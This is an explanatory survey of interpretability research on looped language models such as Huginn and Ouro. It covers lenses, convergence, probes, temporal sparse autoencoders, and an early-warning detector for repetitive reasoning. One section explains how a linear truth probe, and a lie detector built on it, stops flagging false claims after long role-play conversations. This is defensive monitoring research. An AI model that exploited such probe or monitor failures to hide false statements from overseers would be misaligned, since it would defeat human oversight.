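Most of the research concerns two designs, Huginn and Ouro. Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers, in three groups. Two layers, the prelude, turn the text into activations e. Four layers, the core, then run repeatedly on a state s, and the last two, the coda, turn the final state into a prediction. With r passes:

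- Prelude: e = P(text)
- Start: s(0) = random numbers
- Core: s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i = 1 to r
- Coda: next-token probabilities = C(s(r))

With 32 passes, this makes 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 virtual layers.

The core receives e again at every pass. The earlier rule, 0.5h + x, shows why this helps. If x is 3 at every pass, the state approaches 6 from any starting value, and if x is 5, it approaches 10. If the input served only as the starting state and the rule were 0.5h, the state would approach 0 whatever the input was. A loop needs to receive its input again if the effect of its starting state fades with each pass. During training, Huginn starts from a random state and runs for a varying number of passes, averaging 32, so it has to learn to predict well from many starting states and after different numbers of passes.

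Ouro, by contrast, runs its entire stack of layers four times, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. The stack has 24 layers in the version with 1.4 billion parameters and 48 in the version with 2.6 billion. The text enters only once, as the starting state. After every pass, the output layer predicts the next token, and training penalises errors in all four predictions. A small exit gate estimates after each pass whether the model should stop. Zhu and colleagues report that the two versions match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks.

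Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, call Ouro's design a carry loop and Huginn's a re-read loop. They added noise to the starting state of eight looped models. In a carry loop the starting state is the prompt, so the noise damages the prompt itself, and every carry model produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times as large as the state. Noise fifty times as large as the state left the re-read models largely unaffected.

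### Lenses that turn a state into words

A language model's output layer scores each token in the vocabulary by how well the final state matches that token's vector. The logit lens applies this layer to an earlier state. Suppose the vector for "6" is (1, 0) and the vector for "7" is (0, 1). The state (2, 1) gives "6" a score of 2 and "7" a score of 1, so the lens predicts "6". If an earlier layer stores the same information with the coordinates swapped, as (1, 2), and a later layer swaps them back, the lens predicts "7" at the earlier layer even though the network will output "6". Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for some ordinary models, and warned that layers can represent the same feature differently.

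Two other lenses try to correct for this. The coda lens, which suits Huginn, runs the state through the two coda layers before applying the output layer. The Jacobian lens comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses a matrix J that describes how a small change in the current state alters a later one, averaged over many texts:

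J = average of ∂h(later) / ∂h(now)

The lens multiplies the state by the matrix J and then applies the output layer. In the example, J swaps the two coordinates, so (1, 2) becomes (2, 1) and the lens outputs "6".

The averaging can also hide effects from the lens. If a coordinate raises a later one by some amount in half of the texts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average is 0. The lens then shows no effect, even though the coordinate affects the result in every text.

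### The search for hidden steps in arithmetic

If a model reasons through repeated passes instead of in writing, an intermediate result might appear in those passes before the final answer. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such results in Huginn, using 2,000 questions with two operations on three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2. They instructed the model to give only the answer and ran 16 passes per token. Huginn answered 19% of the questions correctly.

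The readings depended heavily on the layer and the lens. After the core's fourth layer, the logit lens produced words such as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens produced mostly digits and the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification". A researcher using only one lens might have concluded that the numbers disappear and return on every pass. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is different because its output has to suit both the coda and the first layer of the next pass.

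For their main test, Lu and colleagues used the third layer with the logit lens and the fourth with the coda lens, where the readings were clearest. They selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. After each pass, they ranked all tokens by score and tracked the ranks of both results. If Huginn worked step by step, 6 should approach the top first and 7 later. Instead, both rose quickly during the first few passes, with the final answer ahead. Around the sixth pass, the intermediate result moved ahead of the final answer in most examples. This could mean that the model re-evaluates its answer, but Lu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

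The study found little evidence of a hidden chain of thought, without ruling one out. It used the word "the" as its comparison token, which doesn't control for the question calling for a number. All digits may rise together in the readings, so an unrelated digit would have been a better comparison. The lenses could also have missed an intermediate result that the model stores without making it a likely output.

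Huginn's results on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, support the same cautious conclusion, because extra passes did not replace written reasoning. Without written reasoning, its accuracy rose only from 3.1% with four passes to 4.9% with 32, and more than 32 passes did not help. With written reasoning, it reached 24.9% under strict scoring.

Other designs can give clearer results. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examines models that reason in hidden tokens. On logical problems, these models could almost always give the same answers without the hidden tokens. Where the tokens were necessary, the researchers could decode the expected reasoning in up to 65% to 93% of correctly answered cases. It therefore helps to check whether a model needs its hidden computation before looking for steps in it.

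### Why some loops converge

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped models for 128 passes. Huginn, Parcae (which re-reads its input), and a version of Llama that researchers had converted into a looped model all approached a fixed point, while Ouro 1.4B kept drifting. Unlike Sussillo and Barak's search, this test finds only fixed points that the state approaches.

Each layer has its own fixed point, as a block of two layers shows. Suppose the state X returns to itself after layers B₁ and B₂, so B₂(B₁(X)) = X. Let Y = B₁(X) be the state between them. Then B₁(B₂(Y)) = B₁(X) = Y, so Y also repeats. For example, if B₁ doubles its input and B₂ divides its input by 4 and adds 3, the state settles at 12 after the first layer and 6 after the second.

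Attention patterns also settle, because the same weights receive nearly the same states on every pass. Blayney and colleagues prove that if the states stay bounded, a layer's attention pattern changes by at most a constant times the change in its input. Over the eight passes they measured, each layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern on other passes. This was true even of Ouro, though its patterns drifted when they ran it for more passes.

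To explain convergence, they separate the update into a linear part and the rest. With x for the state and e for the input:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + N(x(t), e)

N contains everything nonlinear. If we ignore N, a difference between two runs with the same input shrinks to zero when the spectral radius of A (the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues) is below 1. For a transformer that doesn't receive its input again, A is the identity matrix, so its spectral radius is 1 and differences don't shrink. Blayney and colleagues measured a spectral radius of 0.48 in the converted Llama, which does receive its input again.

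This argument doesn't cover Huginn or Ouro, because both rescale the state in a way that doesn't fit the equation. Even where the equation fits, a small spectral radius favours convergence but doesn't guarantee it, because N can prevent it. For example, the rule x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 2 tanh(x(t)) has A = 0.5, but from almost any small starting value it ends up alternating between about 1.03 and −1.03.

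Training experiments give better evidence that the linear part matters. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 passes, replacing A with a single number. When that number was 0.25, the model remained stable far beyond 16 passes, but when it was 1.0, the state kept growing and predictions got worse outside the trained range. In untrained 12-layer networks, re-feeding the input produced fixed points under most ways of rescaling the state. Networks that used Ouro's rescaling remained unstable even with the input re-fed, so the missing input may not be the only reason Ouro drifts.

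Whether Ouro converges also depends on its size and on the test. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six passes and called a token settled if the late changes in its state were less than a quarter as large as the early ones. By this measure, 93% to 96% of tokens settled in the 2.6B version, but only 10% to 19% did in the 1.4B version, which Blayney and colleagues tested. However, shrinking changes don't guarantee that the state approaches a fixed point. If it moves by 1, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in the same direction, the fifth change is less than a quarter of the first, but the total distance grows without limit.

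A few tokens in Huginn never reach a fixed point and instead circle or keep drifting in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found this in 0.02% of tokens without a system prompt and 0.14% with a long prompt that gave the model a persona. With the persona prompt, 2.8% of questions contained at least one such token. The exact rates depend on thresholds they chose by eye.

### Readability depends on training

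Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, compared Ouro-2.6B and Huginn with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary language model. On eight prompts, they measured how often the logit lens's top token was the token the model actually wrote next:

| Where they applied the logit lens | Matches with the next token |
|---|---|
| Ouro, in the middle of a pass | 1–7% |
| Ouro, at the end of a pass | 64–71% |
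| Huginn, throughout the repeated core | 15–25% |
| Huginn, after the coda | 63% |
| Qwen, layers 8 to 40 | At most 9% |

Ouro's training explains its pattern well, because it required the output layer to make good predictions at the end of every pass but not at the layers in between. Results on ordinary text support this explanation. The logit lens agreed with the model's final choice for 92% of tokens at the end of the third pass, but for only 71% one layer before the end of the fourth, although that layer is 47 layers closer to the output. Low readability in the middle of a pass is therefore poor evidence that the model has not yet worked out its answer.

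Huginn's training varied the number of passes instead of applying the output layer to a fixed series of intermediate states, so the coda and output layer had to work with states from many depths. Wang and Reid suggest that this indirect pressure made Huginn weakly readable throughout. This is plausible, but training applied the output layer only after the coda, not directly to layers inside the core. Huginn and Ouro also differ in their data and in how they receive the input, so comparing the two finished models can't isolate the cause.

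The two studies of Huginn also differ on the core's last layer. Lu and colleagues found it the hardest to read with the logit lens, but Wang and Reid found that the lens gave the highest probability to the correct next token there. Lu and colleagues used arithmetic questions and Wang and Reid used chat prompts, which may explain the difference. A result about one layer on one task may not hold for other tasks.

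The Jacobian lens can fail at the boundary between passes. When Wang and Reid aimed it at Ouro's final state, it gave punctuation throughout the first three passes. They then fitted a separate lens for each pass, aimed at the end of that pass, and found meaningful words, which showed that the punctuation came from the original lens and not from a lack of content. For a question about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the first pass gave words such as "boots" and "footwear", and the second gave "Italy", which was not in the prompt.

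This is also a better example of a hidden step than anything Lu and colleagues found in Huginn. In a version about the currency before 2002, Ouro correctly answered "lira". Readings of "euro" peaked on the second pass, while readings of "Italy" increased with each pass. Huginn answered "euro", and the lens hardly ever read "Italy" in it.

### Stored or recomputed content

A reading that stays the same over many passes suggests that the model is storing something. For a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, Wang and Reid could read "Tokyo" in Huginn from about the second pass to the end. They used interventions to test whether the state was storing the answer or the core was recomputing it from the re-fed input.

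First, they removed the re-fed input partway through and left the state untouched. The correct answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one pass, and then to around 40,000, which is close to chance. The collapse might have other causes, because running without the input did not occur in Huginn's training. A second intervention, which avoids this problem, replaced the re-fed input with that of another prompt that differed by one word. Huginn then gave the other prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when they made the change at the twelfth of 16 passes. The old answer faded within about two passes. Huginn had therefore been recomputing its answer the whole time, which the constant reading could not have shown.

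Ouro doesn't receive its input again, but its later passes can still restore content that a researcher has changed. Wang and Reid replaced a concept in Ouro's state, such as a country, with another of the same kind and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38% of trials when they made the replacement on passes two to four, and in 21% when they made it only on the second. In the failed second-pass trials, the new answer had reached a median rank of 7 by the end of that pass but fell to 44 by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place.

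Deletions gave an even more misleading result. Deleting the single direction for a concept on the second pass left all 42 previously correct answers correct, as if the model did not use the concept there. But deleting ten directions left only 6 of the 42 correct, while deleting ten directions for random tokens left 87% to 97% of answers intact across the three models. As with the edited plans in the Sokoban agent, later passes can undo a small change.

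### Predictions that change while the answer stays the same

For many tokens, the model's top choice stops changing long before the last pass. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in six of their eight models, including all four versions of Ouro, 76% to 89% of answer tokens had their final top choice after the first pass. In these six models, 73% to 88% of the change in the probabilities came after the top choice had stopped changing. Huginn was slower. Its top choice was final for 33% of tokens after one pass, and it took eight to eleven passes to reach 90%.

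These percentages count every token in an answer, including many that are easy to predict from the preceding text, so they are a weaker guide to the few tokens on which a calculation depends. When Wang and Reid asked Ouro for 47 + 38, "eighty" was already readable at the end of the second pass, but the answer did not settle in the middle layers until the fourth.

A state can also settle while the prediction is still changing. Huginn's state settled for 98% to 100% of tokens by Olszowiec and colleagues' measure, but its top prediction changed 1.4 to 1.7 times per token as the layers repeated. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a small late change in the state is enough to reverse their order.

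Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, studied the opposite case, in which scores change greatly but the winner doesn't. Suppose a multiple-choice question has three answers:

| Answer | Score now | Final score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| B | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| C | −1 | 4 | +5 |

If we knew only that no score would change by more than 5, we couldn't rule out a new winner. But most of the change is a rise that all three answers share, which doesn't affect their order. B also loses ground to A, and C gains only 1 point on A after starting 4 points behind, so A stays ahead. In Huginn and Ouro-1.4B, Luo and Yu found that they could establish the final winner earlier by considering which answers gained on the leader and how far behind each had been. The improvement averaged 22% to 34% of the total number of passes, beyond what they gained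 by removing the shared rise.

Luo and Yu's calculation requires the final scores, so it explains why an answer remained stable but can't be used to decide when to stop a running model. An answer that takes the lead early and keeps it may still be wrong, so they measure agreement with the final choice separately from accuracy.

Running more passes can make some predictions worse. Olszowiec and colleagues tested how well each pass predicted the next token of the prompt. The basic Ouro models did best after about four passes, the number used in training, while the versions tuned for reasoning usually did best after one or two. But predicting the text of a problem is different from solving it, and this test would not have shown how much a second pass helps with competition mathematics. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) points to Zhu and colleagues' results,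 in which the reasoning version of Ouro-2.6B scored 19.0 with one pass and 68.6 with two.

### Predicting a correct answer before the model gives it

Kirin also tested whether probes can predict whether a looped model will answer correctly. Ouro-RLTT, a version of Ouro-2.6B with additional reinforcement learning, had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe received activations from three layers on all four passes, averaged over the question and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. Kirin excluded reasoning that had already stated an answer.

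The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 using the model's probabilities for its own tokens. However, the probe might only have been detecting hard questions. On a second set of 1,164 questions, a baseline that also used facts such as the length of the required proof scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the uncertainty range for this improvement included zero.

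A better test compares a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, so that difficulty is equal. By chance, the probe would score the correct answer higher in half of the pairs:

| Test | Pairs | Correct answer scored higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions, Ouro-RLTT, held-out questions | 73 | 74% | 64–83% |
| Logic questions, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 102 | 57% | 46–67% |
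| GSM8K, Ouro-RLTT | 253 | 53% | 45–61% |

Difficulty alone can't explain the first result. But a simple classifier that used only the words of the question and the first 48 tokens also scored 75%, so the visible text contained a similar signal. The probe's success was also concentrated in pairs where the wrong answer appeared in the text before the correct one, so the probe may have detected reasoning that was rushing towards a conclusion. The other two tests are inconclusive because their intervals include both chance and a useful effect.

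Kirin then trained a different probe to rank finished answers by quality, and applied it to each pass. At layer 8, the probe chose the best answer in 40% of cases on the first pass, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, where chance was 28%. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 33% to 42%, so the first-pass result was barely better than this control. At two deeper layers, a probe trained on the fourth pass worked about as well on the first pass as one trained on the first pass. The same direction therefore seems to carry the information throughout, but more weakly at first. A probe of this kind also worked on an ordinary transformer, so the information can be read without looping, but looping lets researchers see when it becomes clearer.

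These experiments don't show that the model itself uses the information. Kirin tried pushing the activations along directions that probes had found and giving more passes to questions that the probe marked as hard, but neither improved the answers.

Lam-Muir found that a probe for answers the model can't yet produce sometimes cannot measure when such early signals appear during training. Questions are removed from the test once the model learns to answer them, so the probe is tested on a different set at each stage of training. A change in its accuracy could therefore come from a change in the model or in the questions.

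### Unreadable, readable and converged states

Failure to read information from a state shows only that a particular method did not find it at that point. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) demonstrates this with a digit copied from a question. Each prompt had ten versions that differed only in that digit, so any difference between their later activations must come from it. At the last token of the prompt in Ouro-1.4B, a probe that compared the ten versions identified the digit with 92% to 97% accuracy. An ordinary probe, which receives one prompt at a time, reached 15% to 23%, where chance was 10%.

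The Jacobian lens also can't distinguish missing content from content that is present but not currently in use, because it measures influence on later states. Interventions can give stronger evidence of absence because they don't depend on decoding. In two-step arithmetic problems, Shalev Merin replaced the entire state at every layer and at all five positions between the first step's equation and the token before the answer. If the model had carried the first result forward on its own, the final answer should have changed accordingly, but it did in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the state at one of the original numbers changed the answer in 88% to 90% of pairs.

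A probe may be able to read a value from a model's state even if the model never computed that value. Shalev Merin found that every token he varied, including an irrelevant colour word, left a trace in the state at the end of the prompt, so a probe that reads a sum there might be computing it from traces of the two numbers. With stricter controls, he found weak evidence that Ouro-1.4B represents a sum when the problem calls for addition and a difference when it calls for subtraction. Swapping this part of the state between problems changed the answer in 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions, which he considers too little to settle whether the model uses it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) likewise argues that researchers need controls and causal tests before they interpret patterns in hidden reasoning.

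Once the state has converged, further passes on the same input should change it little, and each layer's attention should stay nearly the same, though the model's answer can still be wrong. If the loop reaches the same fixed point from every starting state, that point contains no record of the path taken, so evidence about the path has to come from earlier passes or from interventions. Convergence also applies to only one token at a time. Adding that token to the text changes the model's input, and the next series of passes may end in a different state.

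## What do readings at single tokens miss over a long text or conversation?

Most tools for reading a language model's activations treat each token separately. A single reading can still reveal something about the whole text, because attention copies information from earlier tokens into the current position. But these tools interpret the same activation the same way whether it occurs at the start of a text or after a long conversation.

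### How a sparse autoencoder treats time

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from a large collection of activations. The dictionary usually has more directions than an activation has numbers. Write x(t) for the activation at token t, D for the matrix whose columns are the directions, and z(t) for the code, which lists how much of each direction the activation contains. An encoder, typically a single layer, computes z(t) from x(t), and Dz(t) is the reconstruction. Training on T tokens minimises:

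(1/T) Σ [‖x(t) − Dz(t)‖² + λR(z(t))]

The first term is the reconstruction error. R penalises codes that use many directions, often by adding up the amounts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.95, 0.32). The first two directions can reconstruct the activation with amounts of 3 and 1, which add up to 4. The third alone can reconstruct it almost perfectly with an amount of 3.16, so the objective favours the third. Some versions, such as TopK autoencoders, instead limit the number of directions by keeping only the K largest amounts.

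Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, work out what this objective assumes about time. They treat training as a search for the most probable codes given the activations. By Bayes' rule:

−log P(codes | activations) = −log P(activations | codes) − log P(codes) + constant

If reconstruction errors follow a normal distribution, the first term on the right is the squared error, up to a scale factor. The penalty then takes the place of −log P(codes). Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the probability is a product:

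P(z(1), …, z(T)) ∝ exp(−λR(z(1))) × … × exp(−λR(z(T)))

A probability with a separate factor for each token describes independent events, like repeated rolls of a die. All the factors have the same form, so the objective also assumes that codes have the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end.

For example, suppose a concept is present with strength 1 at four of eight tokens. A sparse autoencoder's sparsity penalty is 4λ whether these are tokens 1 to 4 or tokens 1, 3, 6 and 8, although a topic is more likely to last for four tokens in a row than to come and go. Shuffling all the tokens before training would leave the objective unchanged, so the autoencoder can't learn anything from their order, just like a probe trained on unordered snapshots of the two rotating networks.

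The assumption doesn't force the codes to be independent. If a direction for legal language is strongly present in 300 activations in a row, the encoder can detect it in each one. But if a steady explanation and a flickering one reconstruct the activations equally well and have the same total penalty, the objective doesn't favor the steady one.

Limiting how many directions each code may use causes another problem. Suppose the activations lie on a circle, the dictionary has a direction every 30°, and each code may use only one. The points at 14° and 16° are almost identical, but the first gets the direction at 0° and the second the direction at 30°. Adding directions to the dictionary reduces the reconstruction error but creates more such boundaries. Lubana and colleagues prove more generally that if the activations can vary locally in at least as many ways as a code has directions, and reconstruction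 is accurate, some neighbouring activations must get different sets of directions. A slow, continuous change in the activations can then look like a series of unrelated concepts switching on and off.

### How much an activation shares with earlier text

Lubana and colleagues compared these assumptions with activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. At each position, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations across many texts, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. This dimension rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics were the same at every position. As a text continues, an autoencoder with a fixed limit on directions therefore has to represent more variation without using more directions.

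They also measured how well a weighted sum of earlier activations could approximate each token's activation. With 500 earlier tokens, the best-fitting sum explained up to 80% of the variance.

A small part of the 80% is automatic, because Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions and even 500 random directions would explain about 22% of a random vector. The calculation also uses the current activation to choose the weights, so the 80% measures how much of that activation can be built from earlier ones. The share that could be predicted before the token arrives may be much smaller. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with activations being independent over time.

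### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts:

x(t) ≈ Dz_p(t) + Dz_n(t)

An attention layer computes the predictable code z_p as a weighted average of codes from earlier tokens. A sparse autoencoder then encodes what is left over as the new code z_n. The sparsity penalty applies only to z_n, so the method assumes independence over time only for the new part.

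Suppose the two earlier activations are (4, 0) and (2, 0), and the current one is (3, 1). If the attention layer weights the earlier two equally, the predictable part is their average, (3, 0), and the new part is the remainder, (0, 1). An ordinary autoencoder would encode (3, 1) without separating these parts. The "predictable" part is not strictly predicted from the earlier activations alone, because the attention layer also uses the current activation to choose its weights.

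Most readers of the sentence "The old man the boat" first take "the old man" to be a person, then find that this leaves the sentence without a verb. In the correct reading, "the old" are the people and "man" is a verb meaning "to crew". A transformer can't go back and change its activation at "man" when "boat" arrives, so either that activation has to leave both readings open or later positions have to make up for the mistake.

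When Lubana and colleagues grouped the words of such sentences by the similarity of their codes, ordinary autoencoders produced groups that fitted the misleading reading. The predictable codes produced groups that fitted the correct one. The researchers then generated 50 ambiguous sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". If the code at the verb keeps both readings open, they argue, its similarity to the subject should be about the same in both sets. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Priors in Time*, give the average similarities, where 1 means that two codes point in the same direction:

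| Code | Verb and subject, in the two sets | Verb and object, in the two sets |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 0.09 and 0.38 | 0.78 and 0.75 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 0.05 and 0.44 | 0.77 and 0.77 |
| New part | −0.06 and 0.29 | 0.25 and 0.52 |
| Predictable part | 0.47 and 0.44 | 0.85 and 0.79 |

The predictable part is by far the most consistent between the two sets. However, the evidence that ordinary autoencoders favour the wrong reading comes from the groupings of individual sentences. These averages don't show it, because every method placed the verb closer to the object than to the subject in both sets.

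The predictable part changes smoothly from token to token partly because of how it is computed. Neighbouring tokens have nearly the same context, so averages over that context will be similar whatever the sentence means. Using a plain running average of earlier activations as a baseline would show how much of the result depends on what the attention layer has learned.

The same caution applies to longer texts, where the method's advantage was clearest. Lubana and colleagues divided the activations into a slowly changing half and a quickly changing half, and measured how closely each code reproduced the pattern of similarities within each half. A score of 1 would be a perfect match:

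| Code | Slow half | Fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

In stories, the predictable codes were much more similar within an event than between events. In conversations, they separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. Ordinary autoencoders tended to group tokens by word, for example by putting every "and" in the story together.

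Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructed activations about as well as the best ordinary autoencoder. Its error was lower on stories (0.139 versus 0.152), the same on web text, and slightly higher on computer code. The comparison also favored it, because its predictable code has no sparsity penalty and can use any number of directions.

Evidence that the model uses the predictable part is limited. In one experiment, the model read a random walk through a small network of words, and its predictions came to follow the connections between them. When the researchers replaced the current word's position in the predictable code with another word's, the next prediction changed to match for four of nine words. The same edit never worked with the other codes.

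The method also works best in the middle of a model. In a layer about 81% of the way through Llama, the new part came to account for most of the reconstruction during training. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that is no longer needed to predict the next token. If so, ordinary autoencoders may suit those layers well.

### When "factual" changes sides

Temporal Feature Analysis uses one dictionary for the whole text, so it still relies on the assumption that each direction keeps its meaning throughout. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption for directions that seem to represent whether a statement is true.

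They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions with each possible answer, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the answer token to distinguish factual from non-factual answers. For each question, they calculated a margin by subtracting the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one. If the true answer scores 2 and the false one −1, the margin is 3. If the scores later change to −0.5 and 1.5, the margin is −2, which means the false answer scores as more factual than the true one.

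Lampinen and colleagues caused this with a simple prompt that told the model it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. A probe trained on isolated questions then had a negative margin on new science questions. One explanation is that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one, rather than whether an answer was factual. The researchers therefore added opposite-day questions to the training data, labelled with the real facts, and the new probe stayed accurate with and without the opposite-day prompt.

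This more robust probe still failed in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither conversation; the researchers replayed them as if it had. The probe's margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

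| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The correct answers about consciousness are open to dispute, so the chakra conversation is the clearer case.

The probe's boundary seems to have stayed roughly where it was while the activations for one topic moved across it. If the probe's direction had reversed its meaning, its results on the general questions would have reversed too. The failure is hard to notice because someone who checked the probe mid-conversation with ordinary science questions would find that it still worked, even while it rated false claims about the current topic as factual. A lie detector built on such a probe would miss those claims.

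Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the activations reflect the role the model is playing, rather than a change in its beliefs. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings swung back and forth with each change of speaker. Clearly fictional science-fiction stories changed the readings much less. When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the readings flipped much as they had in the replay, so the flip did not depend on whether the model had written the words.

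The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion version, so it may grow with model size. Pushing the activations along the same direction also sometimes had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation. These interventions don't establish whether the model uses the information the probes decoded, because they acted before the answer, while the probes read the answer token itself. The study also covers only a few conversations and doesn't identify the mechanism behind the change.

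A single reading after the conversation can't reveal that anything has changed. To detect a change, researchers can ask a copy of the model the same question without the conversation and compare the two readings. A large difference would be a warning sign that the probe's training no longer matches the situation, though it wouldn't show which reading is right.

### Paths across layers

Some researchers try to avoid the problems of single readings by using the whole path of activations through the network. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) uses this path to distinguish correct from incorrect answers. The path runs mainly across layers rather than tokens, so it shows how the model processes each token but not how the meaning of a direction changes over a conversation.

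They begin with the displacement, the change that a layer makes to the residual stream:

d(ℓ, t) = r(ℓ+1, t) − r(ℓ, t)

The path's speed at each layer is the length of the displacement. If an activation moves from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and then to (3, 5), its speed is 5 at the first layer and 1 at the second. Damirchi and colleagues also calculated acceleration, curvature and total distance. Speed was the best predictor of correct answers, but none of the four consistently matched the model's own accuracy across datasets. All four measures discard the direction of movement.

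The researchers trained an LSTM on the full displacements, layer by layer and token by token. A text of 50 tokens in a 32-layer model gives a sequence of about 1,600 displacements. They report that this classifier outperformed linear probes on single layers, including on datasets it was not trained on. It was also better at distinguishing toxic messages from harmless ones that quote toxic words.

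Damirchi and colleagues attribute the improvement to leaving out the activations themselves, which contain a lot of information about specific words. But adding up the displacements gives back the activations, apart from the starting value. If the values are 5, 7 and 6, the displacements are 2 and −1, and their running total gives the later values relative to 5. An LSTM can easily keep such a total. The improvement might therefore come from the extra layers and tokens, or from a more powerful classifier. Giving the same LSTM the raw activations from every layer would help separate these explanations.

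The combined sequence isn't a trajectory in the usual sense either. The first layer of each token follows the last layer of the token before it, but when the text is supplied in advance, that last layer has no effect on the next token's early layers. The classifier reads a record of many computations placed end to end, which can be useful for prediction without showing how one state produces the next.

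### Reasoning that goes in circles

When a model generates text, each token feeds back into the next, and this feedback can trap the model in repetition. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that repeat themselves while working through a problem. It used 700 problems written for the study that tend to cause this, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got stuck on 62% of them, while the closed models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 got stuck on about 5% in their thinking modes. On SuperGPQA, a more ordinary benchmark, the DeepSeek model got stuck on 7.5% of problems.

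Some of the loops consist of repeated digits. In others, which occurred mostly in reasoning models, the model repeats whole statements. It typically gets stuck, writes something like "But wait", tries again, and gets stuck at the same point. It attends mainly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Once the recent tokens are repetitive, the model attends to them more and more, which makes it more likely to write them again.

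Duan and colleagues compared the activations at the same word in successive repetitions of a loop. The similarity rose to nearly 1, so the state at that word almost returned to its earlier value each time. This resembles a limit cycle, but the full state can't repeat exactly because every repetition adds keys and values to the cache. That accumulation also strengthens the loop. The researchers call the loop an attractor. The best evidence for an attractor would be that the model returns to the loop after a disturbance, and random sampling provides a rough test. More randomness made loops less common but didn't eliminate them.

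The loop appeared in the activations before the text repeated word for word. Duan and colleagues averaged the final-layer activations over each sentence and sorted the averages into 200 clusters. The model was already cycling through the same clusters while its sentences were still worded differently. A reader might have noticed the loop at that stage too, since the sentences already had similar meanings. A monitor that compares the meaning of sentences, or counts words such as "But" and "Wait", might also detect it early.

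Duan and colleagues built a warning system from these activations. A linear classifier gives each sentence i a score x(i), which is higher when the activations resemble those in a loop. A running sum then accumulates the evidence:

S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + x(i) − r)

Here r is the average score in normal reasoning. Scores below r reduce the sum, but it can't fall below 0. The system raises an alarm when the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences. Suppose r is 0.2, the threshold is 1, and the sum has to exceed it for two sentences in a row:

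| Sentence | Score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The high score at sentence 2 has no lasting effect. The scores at sentences 4 to 7 are no higher, but together they trigger an alarm at sentence 7. A detector that checked each sentence separately could not distinguish the two cases.

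Across eight models, the system detected 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat, usually about 40 sentences in advance. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal runs. Waiting for the evidence to persist reduced false alarms considerably. When a single sentence above the threshold was enough, the system caught more loops (72% to 86%) but raised false alarms in 40% to 62% of normal runs.

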